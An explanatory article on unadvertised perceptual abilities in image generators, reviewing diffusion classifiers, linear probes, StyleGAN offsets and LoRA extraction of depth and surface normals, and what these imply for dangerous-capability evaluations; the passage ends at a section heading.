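# Hidden perceptual abilities in generative models and what they mean for capability evaluation

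## Generative models, visual perception and tests of dangerous capabilities

A generative model is a neural network that produces new data resembling its training data, such as text, photographs, video or DNA sequences. Developers build each model for a purpose and document a way to use it, called its intended interface. With a text-to-image model, the user types a description and gets back a picture. Researchers keep finding that these models also have hidden abilities, which developers do not advertise and users cannot readily see through the intended interface. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro a small amount of extra training. The resulting model, Vision Banana, matched or beat specialist software at outlining objects and measuring distance.

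This matters outside computer vision because AI companies now test their models for dangerous abilities and choose safeguards based on the scores. If a photograph generator can have an unadvertised ability to measure distance, a tester who uses a model only as its developer intended may miss a dangerous one.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many image generators, including the widely used Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the method could make high-quality pictures. Training starts by spoiling a real photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$, in proportions that depend on a step number $t$:

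$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the photograph's weight in the mixture is about 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, when the mixture is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy photograph and the step number, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, over many photographs and randomly chosen steps.

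To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise present, and the program removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network expands at the end. It also feeds a numerical encoding of the user's text into the denoising network so that the picture matches the description.

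Nobody explicitly teaches the network about distance, shape or objects. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, trained its first version without explicit depth data. But a network with no information about these things would probably predict noise badly. Halfway through the noise schedule, a photograph has lost its fine detail. If the remaining image suggests a table in front of a window, a good prediction puts the legs on the floor, hides whatever is behind the tabletop and casts the shadow into the room. Rules about shape, distance and light are an efficient way to get all of this right at once.

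That is a reason to investigate, but it proves nothing on its own. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, describe the alternative that the network might have memorized superficial correlations between pixel values and words, with no underlying model of cars or roads. There is some reason to take this alternative seriously. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, argue that generators encode depth and shape, but they also cite work in which generated pictures broke the rules of perspective. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that, for years, networks pretrained to generate images were worse at visual understanding than other kinds of network.

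### Perception tasks and their scores

Most of the evidence about hidden abilities consists of scores on four standard computer vision tasks, which test what a system can recover from a picture.

| Task | Required output | Usual score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | One label for the whole image | Accuracy (higher is better) | 90 correct labels on 100 photographs score 0.90 |
| Segmentation | The set of pixels, or mask, that belongs to an object or category | Intersection over union (higher is better) | A true mask and a predicted mask of 100 pixels each, with 80 in common, score 80/120, or 0.67 |
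| Depth estimation | A distance for every pixel | Relative error (lower is better) | An estimate of 13.71 metres against a measured 12.87 gives 0.065 |
| Surface normal estimation | The direction that the surface at each pixel faces | Angular error (lower is better) | A level floor predicted to tilt by 10 degrees gives an error of 10 degrees |

Intersection over union divides the number of pixels that two masks share by the number that at least one of them covers. The score drops when a mask spills past the edge of an object and also when it misses part of the object. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category, so five dogs form a single "dog" region, and it is usually scored by mean intersection over union, the average across categories. Instance segmentation gives each of the five dogs its own mask. Referring segmentation marks whatever a phrase describes, such as the man in the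 pink shirt. Some researchers instead report the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the summed sizes of the two masks; the example in the table would score 0.80.

Depth is harder than it sounds, because a single photograph throws distance away. A toy car close to the lens and a real car down the street can cover the same pixels. A system has to fall back on what it has learned about the usual sizes of things. Relative depth asks only which parts of the scene are nearer and by what proportion, while metric depth asks for metres. The relative error is

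$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{|\hat d - d|}{d}$$

averaged over pixels, where $d$ is the true distance and $\hat d$ the estimate. The example in the table is real: one of Vision Banana's developers photographed the Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto with a phone and checked the model's estimate against Google Maps. Another common score, written $\delta_1$, is the share of pixels whose estimate lies within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. The temple estimate is off by a factor of about 1.07, so it would count as a hit.

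A surface normal is an arrow of length one pointing straight out of a surface. The angular error is the angle between the predicted arrow and the true one, and researchers report its mean or median over all pixels.

### Ways to look for an ability

Elicitation is any effort to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. The simplest kind is a prompt-only test, which changes only the input. Anyone who can use the product can run one. The tester uploads a photograph and asks for, say, a copy in which the skateboard is pure yellow and everything else is black, and a few lines of code then collect the yellow pixels into a mask. Researchers call such a test zero-shot if the tester has not trained the model for the task. The term does not cover the developer's training data, which may well have contained masks and depth maps.

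Prompt-only tests of image generators can miss an ability when the output is in the wrong format. A generator may draw a skateboard's outline perfectly but shade it in several tones of orange, so the code that looks for a single color finds nothing. Gabeur and colleagues give such formatting errors as part of the reason earlier attempts to prompt generators for vision tasks fell short of the best benchmark scores.

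A linear probe skips the drawn output altogether. As a network works, each layer passes on a grid of numbers, its activations. The tester records these for some pictures with known answers and fits the simplest possible predictor to them. In the depth probes of Chen and colleagues, that predictor was

$$\hat d = \text{Interp}(W a)$$

where $a$ is the activations of one layer, $W$ a single small matrix of weights, and "Interp" a step that enlarges the result to the size of the picture. Only $W$ changes during fitting; the generator stays frozen. The predictor is weak on purpose, since a powerful one might work out depth by itself. Even a weak one can pick up accidental patterns when there are enough activations to choose from, so Chen and colleagues fitted the same probes to a copy of the network with random weights. A copy like that is a control model: it lacks the relevant pretraining, and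 its score shows how much the extraction alone can achieve.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it to make pictures. A probe may also miss information that is present. Du and colleagues object that a probe reads each layer separately, whereas information about a scene may be spread over many layers. Testers need access to the activations to fit a probe. They can easily get this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but they need the developer's cooperation with a closed model.

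Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does so sparingly. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input $a$ gives

$$o = W a + W_u W_l\, a$$

and training touches only $W_u$ and $W_l$. One of the two starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights. If the added matrices have a rank of 2, meaning that $W_u$ has two columns and $W_l$ two rows, they hold 4,000 between them. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than in full fine-tuning of the language model GPT-3. The tester needs the weights, or a developer willing to run the training, along with some labelled examples.

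Full fine-tuning updates every weight. It needs the same access and usually more computing power, and its results are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues point out that if a tester retrains a whole image generator on depth maps and it then estimates depth well, the ability may have been there from the start or the retraining may have created it. They therefore keep the intervention small. Light fine-tuning means further training with few examples, few trained parameters or little compute compared with the original training. LoRA usually qualifies, and so does a short run that updates all the weights. Because how small is small enough is a matter of judgement, testers should report the elicitation budget with the result, meaning the labelled data, compute, skill and access that went into it.

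### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind reasons from the results. The company assembles tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and tries to get the model to score well on them. It then compares the score with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A low score typically supports what the paper calls an inability case, an argument that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm and therefore needs no mitigations.

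Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies this reasoning to a product. Google sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for weapons-related information, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, along with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests, but none of 13 from start to finish in a newer set. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. It also found that the model had reached no critical level in the other areas, and judged it acceptable for deployment. As a safety margin, Google adds safeguards when the evidence cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

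A model that completes an attack in a test has shown that it can, but a failure supports the claim that it lacks the ability only if nobody else will get much more out of it. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company's own testers. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them because the developer published them, can probe and fine-tune the model for as long as they like. If testers miss an ability, the company may therefore release the model with too few safeguards, and it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged that testers cannot yet show, with current methods, that a model lacks a particular harmful ability. They also listed how much access to a model each evaluation needs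 as an unsolved problem.

### Competence and performance

Failing a test does not always mean lacking the ability being tested, a problem psychologists faced long before AI developers did. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machine vision, using infants and a chimpanzee as examples. Babies drop their toys as if they did not understand gravity, but when experimenters show them objects that float without support, they stare for longer, as if surprised. The dropping may therefore come from poor motor control. The chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, had a vocal tract unsuited to speech, so researchers taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but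 never the grammar. His failure is stronger evidence of a missing ability than the babies' is, because the researchers had first removed the most obvious obstacle.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction for machines without referring to knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They warn against treating every failure as proof of missing competence. For example, an experimenter testing grammar can ask a language model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering a question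 about grammar requires more than tracking grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model could not answer a test of reasoning about false beliefs in the required format but showed the relevant competence in its probabilities.

Not everyone accepts the distinction between competence and performance for machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports the linguist Roni Katzir's view that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. This view has some plausibility, since a network can't fail from nerves or clumsiness as a person can. But in the grammar tests, the same weights pass or fail depending on how the experimenter measures them, so it is hard to see how a failure on one measure could settle what the network can do.

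Deciding what counts as ideal conditions is a harder problem. *Just aware enough*, a 2026 paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, cites Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability as reliable success, under appropriate conditions, when the model "tries". If those conditions may include unlimited retraining, almost any large network has almost any ability. If they include only a prompt, a model counts as lacking an ability that an hour of light fine-tuning would bring out, even if that ability could help an attacker.

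Suppose a tester asks an image generator for a depth map and gets back an attractive picture that no software can convert into metres. The network may contain no usable information about distance, or it may contain plenty but never have been trained to express it in the colour code the tester wanted. A failed test through the intended interface does not show which explanation is correct.

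## Class labels, depth and surface normals recovered from Stable Diffusion

In 2023, several research groups looked for perceptual information in Stable Diffusion without relying on a prompt to elicit it. Some compared the network's denoising errors under different class labels, which takes no training. Others fitted linear probes to its activations or used LoRA to make it produce depth maps. Researchers have since repeated some of these tests on newer models, and not all of the early conclusions have held up.

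### Choosing a label by denoising error

Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in a spoiled picture with the help of a text, and an accurate text generally leads to a better prediction. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used this to classify photographs. Suppose a tester has a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog. The tester adds noise to it and runs the network twice, once with the text "Great Pyrenees dog" and once with "Samoyed dog", the name of another white breed. The tester made the noise and can therefore measure the error of each prediction. The text with the smaller error becomes the label. With more candidates and more samples of noise, the method picks

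$$\hat c = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\| \epsilon_j - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t_j}}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t_j}}\,\epsilon_j,\ c\right)\right\|^2$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $c$ a candidate label, $\epsilon_j$ one of $N$ samples of noise, $t_j$ the step that sets how much noise to add, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label is the one that makes the photograph most probable. A diffusion model can't compute that probability exactly, but it is trained to optimize a bound on it, which depends on the label mainly through the denoising error. Li and colleagues simplified the bound by weighting every noise level equally. When they used the exact bound instead, in a related model, accuracy on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet benchmark fell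 from 79.1% to 74.0%, a drop the theory doesn't explain.

The error depends much more on the random noise drawn than on the label, so even averages over thousands of separate samples per label are too imprecise to distinguish similar breeds. The solution is to test every label on the same noisy copies of the image and look only at the differences in error between labels. Clark and Jaini (2023) used the same method in parallel work, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, and found that it cut the number of samples needed by a factor of roughly 100.

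The amount of noise also affects the results. When Li and colleagues used a single noise level on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, a level near the middle of the schedule worked best. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, illustrated why with a generated picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear. They added noise and had Stable Diffusion 3 restore the picture under a correct or an incorrect caption. With a little noise, the result looked the same under both captions. With almost complete noise, the model drew a new picture. The caption changed the picture but left the original recognizable only at levels in between.

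Classifying images this way is slow. For the pet photographs, Li and colleagues tried each of the 37 breeds 25 times, then tried the best five another 225 times, which took 18 seconds per photograph on one graphics card. An ImageNet photograph took about 1,000 seconds. Clark and Jaini conclude that their version is not a practical classifier and recommend it as a way to study what generators have learned. The method also requires more access than an image-generation website offers, because the tester has to read the network's noise predictions.

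### How accurate the labels are

Li and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with two versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP is a standard tool for recognizing objects without task-specific training. They also trained a conventional classifier on Stable Diffusion's activations, using the full labelled training set for each task. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly on five of their eight datasets.

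| Test images | Stable Diffusion, by denoising error | Classifier trained on its activations | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 87.3 | 75.9 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten categories, tiny pictures) | 88.5 | 84.0 | 75.6 | 97.3 |
| Flowers | 66.3 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 79.9 |
| Aircraft models | 26.4 | 35.2 | 19.3 | 42.3 |

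Stable Diffusion beat the smaller CLIP network on seven of the eight datasets and lost to the larger one on all eight. The classifier in the second column of scores had thousands of labels to learn from, but it did worse than the label-free method on six datasets. It used a single layer at a single noise level, and a tester who had tried only that classifier would have underrated the model.

Clark and Jaini got similar results with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which reached 61.9% on ImageNet, and with Google's generator Imagen, which reached 62.7%. The largest public CLIP model scored 75.1%, or 63.4% when they first shrank the photographs to the 64-by-64 pixels that Imagen works with. The generators did better than CLIP on some more unusual tests. In one, each picture combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Imagen classified the picture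 by shape 84.4% of the time, Stable Diffusion 72.5% and CLIP 51.6%. In another, the model had to choose between the correct description of a picture, such as a yellow sphere and a grey cube, and one with the colours swapped. CLIP scored 54%, Stable Diffusion 85% and Imagen 100%, where guessing would give 50%. But when the objects' positions were swapped instead, Stable Diffusion did no better than chance.

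Li and colleagues also found an advantage for Stable Diffusion on Winoground, a benchmark of caption pairs that use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". Stable Diffusion matched both captions to the right pictures in 38.5% of cases, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP, 25% for chance and 89.5% for people. Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses the same OpenCLIP model's text encoder, so the small improvement must come from how the generator connects words to parts of a picture.

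These results are zero-shot in that nobody trained the generator to classify, but Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned pictures, which surely included beagles captioned with the word "beagle". Copying from the training set is a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues applied the filters that Stable Diffusion's developers had used to select training pictures to the test photographs, and in five of the eight datasets fewer than 4% passed, mostly because of low resolution. Higher-resolution copies of the same photographs could still have been in the training data. Both methods also involved a little tuning on labels. Li and colleagues chose between two ways of measuring the error separately for each dataset, and Clark and Jaini based their weighting of noise levels on one they had learned from labelled pictures.

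### Later tests of diffusion classifiers

Jeong and colleagues tested whether the advantage over CLIP was general. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks, all of which require a model to connect objects with their attributes, positions or numbers. CLIP did better on most kinds of task. The generators did well on positions and about as well as CLIP on complex attributes, but worse on recognizing objects and counting. The early comparisons had used few benchmarks, and these happened to suit the generators.

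Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest generator, follows complicated prompts much better than the older versions, but it averaged 39% on the classification tasks, compared with 43% for them. To find out why, Jeong and colleagues had each model classify pictures it had generated. As expected, the models that drew more accurately also classified these pictures more accurately. But Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy on colour and spatial tasks dropped by 33 to 40 percentage points when it classified pictures made by the other versions. It seemed to do well only on pictures in its own glossy, centred style.

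Most of this weakness came from the extraction method. The standard classifier weights all noise levels equally, and for Stable Diffusion 3 many were useless on unfamiliar pictures. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of each dataset to learn better weights and another 5% to check them, without changing the network. Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy rose from 63% to 98% on one test of matching colours to shapes, and from 30% to 42% on a spatial test. The older versions gained little, and after reweighting Stable Diffusion 3 was consistently the best of the three. An evaluator who used only the standard method would have concluded that the newer model was less capable, although a few labelled examples were enough to reverse the ranking.

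A model can score well by using the wrong evidence. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with the OpenCLIP model that shares its text encoder. On 20 ImageNet categories, Stable Diffusion's score fell from 91.4% with the original backgrounds to 72.4% when the background had a conflicting texture, while OpenCLIP's fell only from 97.5% to 90.1%. Stable Diffusion was also 95% accurate at detecting captions that got the largest object wrong, but only 59% accurate when the caption got a small object wrong and a large one right.

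Fathi and colleagues trace both problems to the formula, which adds up the errors over the whole picture, so a wide background or a big fork can outweigh the object in question. They saw the same tendencies in Stable Diffusion 3. The 2026 survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* describes a variant of the classifier that addresses the problem by giving more weight to errors on the main object. If the formula is at fault, the low scores understate what the network has learned about small objects.

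*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers consistently did better than conventional ones on benchmarks where the test data differ from the training data. The paper argues that a generative model cannot rely on one convenient clue because it has to account for the whole input. That fits the result with cats in elephant skin. It may also explain the trouble with backgrounds, since they are part of the input.

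Some researchers now train generators to be better classifiers. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 further with captions but no additional images. Version 1.5 improved on all the main datasets, and version 2.0 improved by about 1 to 2% on some of them. Accuracy fell on two datasets of cluttered or inconsistently labelled scenes.

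### Linear probes for objects and depth

A class label identifies what is in a picture but not where it is or how far away. Chen and colleagues looked for position and depth in the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 while it was generating pictures. They generated 1,000 pictures, using 15 denoising steps for each, and discarded those with offensive content, distorted objects or little or no depth, such as comic art. They also dropped pictures in which TRACER, a program that outlines the most eye-catching object, found nothing. Of the remaining 617 pictures, they used 246 to fit the probes and 371 to test them. They treated TRACER's outlines as the correct masks and took relative depth from a second program, MiDaS.

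The researchers fitted a separate probe for each of the network's 16 self-attention layers, which combine information from across the whole picture, at each of the 15 steps. The probes were tiny. If a layer describes each location with 1,280 numbers, its probe needs only 1,280 weights to turn them into a depth estimate. The probes were also coarse, since such a layer might divide the picture into a 16-by-16 grid, with each cell covering 32 by 32 pixels.

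At the last step, probes on the layers in the second half of the network reached an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 for the main object. For a single mask, that corresponds to an intersection over union of about 0.74. The root mean square error for depth was 0.47. This error is on MiDaS's relative scale, not in metres, so interpreting it requires comparison with a control model, a copy of the network with random weights. The best probes on that copy had a Dice coefficient of 0.30 for the object and an error of 0.95 for depth.

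Chen and colleagues tested whether the probes could be reading depth from the half-finished picture, which passes through the denoising network anyway. They fitted the same kind of probe to the activations of the separate network that compresses and expands Stable Diffusion's pictures. The depth error on the finished picture was 0.84, little better than for the random copy. The main object was easier to find, with a Dice coefficient of 0.71, but only once the picture was clear. At step 5, the Dice coefficient was 0.15 for the compression network and 0.84 for the denoising network.

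Chen and colleagues found that the information appears early in denoising. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2, when the decoded picture would look like almost pure noise to a person. In another, the probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while MiDaS could not recover it from the decoded picture until step 11. Across the test set, the probes improved quickly over the first five steps and hardly at all after that.

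*Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) repeats the basic finding with a different control, comparing linear probes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 features with probes on random vectors of the same size. It reports about a fivefold gap in a short diagnostic test, but that test fits and scores the probe on the same sample, so it shows only that the features are easy to separate. The paper's longer probes support the claim that the features carry three-dimensional structure. Random vectors are also a weaker control than an untrained network, whose features retain some information about the image.

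### Changing the activations to move an object

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, a risk that *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) stresses especially for more flexible probes. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the activations to see how the picture would change. They shifted the main object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide, and reran the generator with the same prompt and starting noise. At each chosen layer, they paused the generator, adjusted the activations until the probe, with its weights fixed, produced the shifted mask, and then let generation continue. They did this only during the first five steps, because later changes no longer moved the object.

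Five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 trials. In the new pictures, the object's outline matched the shifted mask with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 if the object had not moved. Chen and colleagues did the same with shifted depth maps, changing all self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median depth error relative to the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures.

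This is good evidence that the activations the probes read help determine the picture's layout. It is weaker evidence about depth in particular, because shifting a depth map sideways mostly moves things within the plane of the picture. In a smaller experiment that addresses this, Chen and colleagues inserted a copy of an object into the depth map and moved it steadily farther away. The generator drew a second object that receded into the scene, sometimes smaller or out of focus. However, they had to prepare each depth map by hand, and they report only examples, with no score.

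Stable Diffusion generated all the images in these experiments. The probes therefore show that the model represents a scene's layout while generating it, but not that it can estimate depth in a photograph.

### Hidden maps in StyleGAN

A different kind of generator can draw its own depth maps with no change to its weights at all. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN: it learned to make pictures by competing with a second network that tried to tell them from real ones. It turns a list of numbers, the latent code $w$, into a picture $G(w)$ in a single pass. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, looked for one fixed offset $d$ such that $G(w+d)$ would be the depth map of $G(w)$, whatever the value of $w$. To find it, they minimized the average difference

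$$\left\| P(G(w)) - G(w+d) \right\|_1$$

over about 2,000 generated bedrooms, where $P$ is an existing depth program. Often 200 pictures were enough, and the search took less than two minutes on one graphics card.

They found such offsets for depth, surface normals and the outlines of beds, lamps and other objects, as well as for albedo (the colour of a surface without lighting) and shading (the effect of the lighting alone). StyleGAN's depth maps were closer to those of the program ZoeDepth than the maps of four supervised systems were, with an average error of 0.102 against 0.124 for the best of the four. That comparison favours StyleGAN, because ZoeDepth had also guided the search. StyleGAN's error on surface normals was well above that of the supervised systems. But when the lighting changed, its normals stayed nearly constant, as they should, while those of the supervised systems moved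 by about 8 degrees on average.

Bhattad and colleagues tested whether an offset could make StyleGAN perform any image operation by searching for one that would swap the left and right halves of a picture. They found none. This control is fairly easy to pass because a swap moves objects, unlike a depth map, which keeps everything in place. A harder test would have been an operation that leaves objects where they are but is unrelated to the scene.

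The method also works only on pictures that StyleGAN generated. Using it on a photograph requires first finding a latent code that reproduces the photograph, and existing techniques for this changed the codes in a way that made the offsets unreliable.

### Depth and normals through LoRA

Du and colleagues wanted a method that would work on photographs and on several kinds of generator. Their answer was to train LoRA matrices so that the generator outputs a map in place of a picture. For Stable Diffusion, training minimizes

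$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,d\big(G_\theta(x),\,\Phi(x)\big)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $\theta$ the added LoRA weights, $G_\theta$ the generator with those weights, $\Phi$ an existing program that supplies the target map, and $d$ the mean squared difference. ZoeDepth supplied the depth maps and a program called Omnidata-v2 the surface normals. The photograph goes into the denoising network where a noisy picture would normally go, together with a text such as "surface normal". After a single pass, Stable Diffusion's usual decoder turns the output into an image whose three colour channels give the direction of each surface. The method adds no new output layer that could learn the task separately.

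The LoRA matrices are small. At rank 8, they added 1.59 million weights to Stable Diffusion's 943 million, or 0.17%, and they added at most 0.57% to any of the generators that Du and colleagues tried. At rank 2, they added only 0.04% to Stable Diffusion, and the normals were still good. Training also took few labels. With 250 labelled images, the normal maps already looked credible, although the average error was 27.7 degrees. With 4,000, the error fell to 20.3 degrees, and more labels did not reduce it further. At 250 labels, LoRA did better than a linear probe or full fine-tuning.

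Du and colleagues compared the results with DIODE, a set of indoor and outdoor photographs with measured depth data. The table shows the errors of Stable Diffusion and of the two supervised programs that supplied its training targets.

| System | Normals, mean error | Normals, median error | Depth, root mean square error | Depth within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnidata-v2 (normals) and ZoeDepth (depth) | 18.9° | 13.4° | 0.269 | 47.6% |
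| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, one pass | 20.3° | 12.5° | 0.205 | 44.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA, many steps | 23.7° | 19.1° | 0.265 | 43.2% |

In a single pass, Stable Diffusion came close to its teachers and beat them on two of the four measures. Its median error for normals was lower than theirs but its mean error was higher, which suggests that it was more accurate on a typical pixel but made more large mistakes. Running the full denoising process gave sharper maps with larger errors. None of the systems did very well on depth, since each was off by more than a factor of 1.25 on over half of the pixels.

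Stable Diffusion outperformed the models that supplied its training labels, possibly because its LoRA matrices were trained on DIODE's own training photographs, which resemble the test photographs. Although it was trained on few labels, Omnidata-v2 had been trained on more than 12 million labelled images, and its maps transferred some of that knowledge to Stable Diffusion. A tester who already has such a model can produce the labels easily, but one with no supervised model to copy from would have to measure the 250 scenes.

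### What depends on the original training

Du and colleagues repeated the training on a copy of Stable Diffusion's denoising network with random weights, and it failed to produce surface normals. The LoRA matrices therefore could not learn the task by themselves from the available labels, and needed something from the network's original training. The control does not show whether the pretrained network contains surface normals in a nearly finished form or more general visual features from which the matrices could easily construct them. Du and colleagues got comparable scores from DINOv2, which does not generate images, so what the original training contributed need not be specific to generators.

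The method failed on one pretrained generator, the version of StyleGAN-XL (a larger successor to StyleGAN) trained on ImageNet. This version gave crude normals and depth with visible artefacts, and no usable albedo or shading. The version trained on faces gave good normals. Du and colleagues blame the ImageNet generator, whose pictures were unconvincing. This is plausible, since the two versions share a design, but ImageNet, with its thousand categories, is also a much harder task than a set of aligned faces.

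They found the same link between image generation and perception in other models. The recovered surface normals improved from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.2 to 1.5, as did the quality of the generated images. They also compared three generators trained on faces, using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones.

| Generator trained on faces | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | Mean error of normals |
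|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 9.6 | 20.0° |
| StyleGAN-v2 | 3.6 | 16.9° |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.2 | 15.3° |

Du and colleagues conclude that a generator learns about the scene as a by-product of learning to draw well. The trend is consistent but rests on two groups of three models. The face generators differ in design as well as quality, and Du and colleagues scored them against Omnidata-v2's estimates because generated faces have no true geometry to measure. The trend also may not hold for every model. Stable Diffusion 3 draws better than its predecessors, but with the standard classifier it recognized real pictures less well than they did until Jeong and colleagues adjusted the extraction.

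Du and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the generators use this information when they make pictures. A LoRA matrix might draw on features that serve another purpose in ordinary generation. Chen and colleagues' interventions partly answer this question for depth and object position in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they did not cover surface normals, albedo or shading. The question matters for explaining how Stable Diffusion draws a room, but not for training the matrices to produce depth maps.

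## A small diffusion model that has an ability before prompts can reach it

Stable Diffusion was trained on too many captioned pictures for anyone to trace when it began to represent depth or what caused it to. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* by training small diffusion models on a few thousand pictures they made themselves. They saved copies of each network during training and tested whether the copies could draw a kind of picture missing from the training data. For part of the training, the network could already draw such a picture, but an ordinary prompt did not produce one.

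### Three kinds of circle and a missing fourth

Each picture is 32 pixels wide and shows a single circle in a random place. In the main experiment, Park and colleagues trained the models on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for small blue ones. Each prompt is a list of four numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue in the circle and its size. A separate classifier, which made no errors on held-out pictures, judged whether each result had the right colour and size.

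Park and colleagues place these pictures in a concept space, whose axes are properties that vary independently. They assume an invertible process $\mathcal{G}$ that turns a list of concept values $z$ into a picture, and the concept space is the set of all such lists. With two colours and two sizes, the four kinds of circle form the corners of a square, and the models see three of them in training. They say a model can alter a concept if, for any class in its training data, it can also produce the class that differs only in that concept. An ability counts even if only an unusual method brings it out.

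How fast a model learns a concept depends on the concept signal,

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

which is how much the picture changes when the value of concept $i$ changes slightly. A red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a blue of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) give a strong colour signal. Two greyish shades, (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), give a weak one. A model that ignores a concept with a strong signal makes larger errors in training, so it gains more by learning it. When Park and colleagues increased the contrast between the colours or the difference between the sizes, the models needed fewer steps to get that concept right in small blue circles.

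The signal also determined the early mistakes. If size had the stronger signal, a model given the prompt for a small blue circle first drew small red ones. It got the more conspicuous property right and took the other from a training class, which Park and colleagues call concept memorization. Plotted in the square over the course of training, the model's pictures headed for the small red corner and then turned sharply towards small blue. A simple equation reproduces such paths by having the model chase a moving target,

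$$d(t) = \tilde z + \frac{\hat z - \tilde z}{1 + e^{-(t-\hat t)}}$$

where $\tilde z$ is the memorized class, $\hat z$ the correct one and $\hat t$ the time of the switch. The simulated paths look much like the real ones, but the switch is built into the equation, which therefore describes the turn without explaining it.

### Two ways around the ordinary prompt

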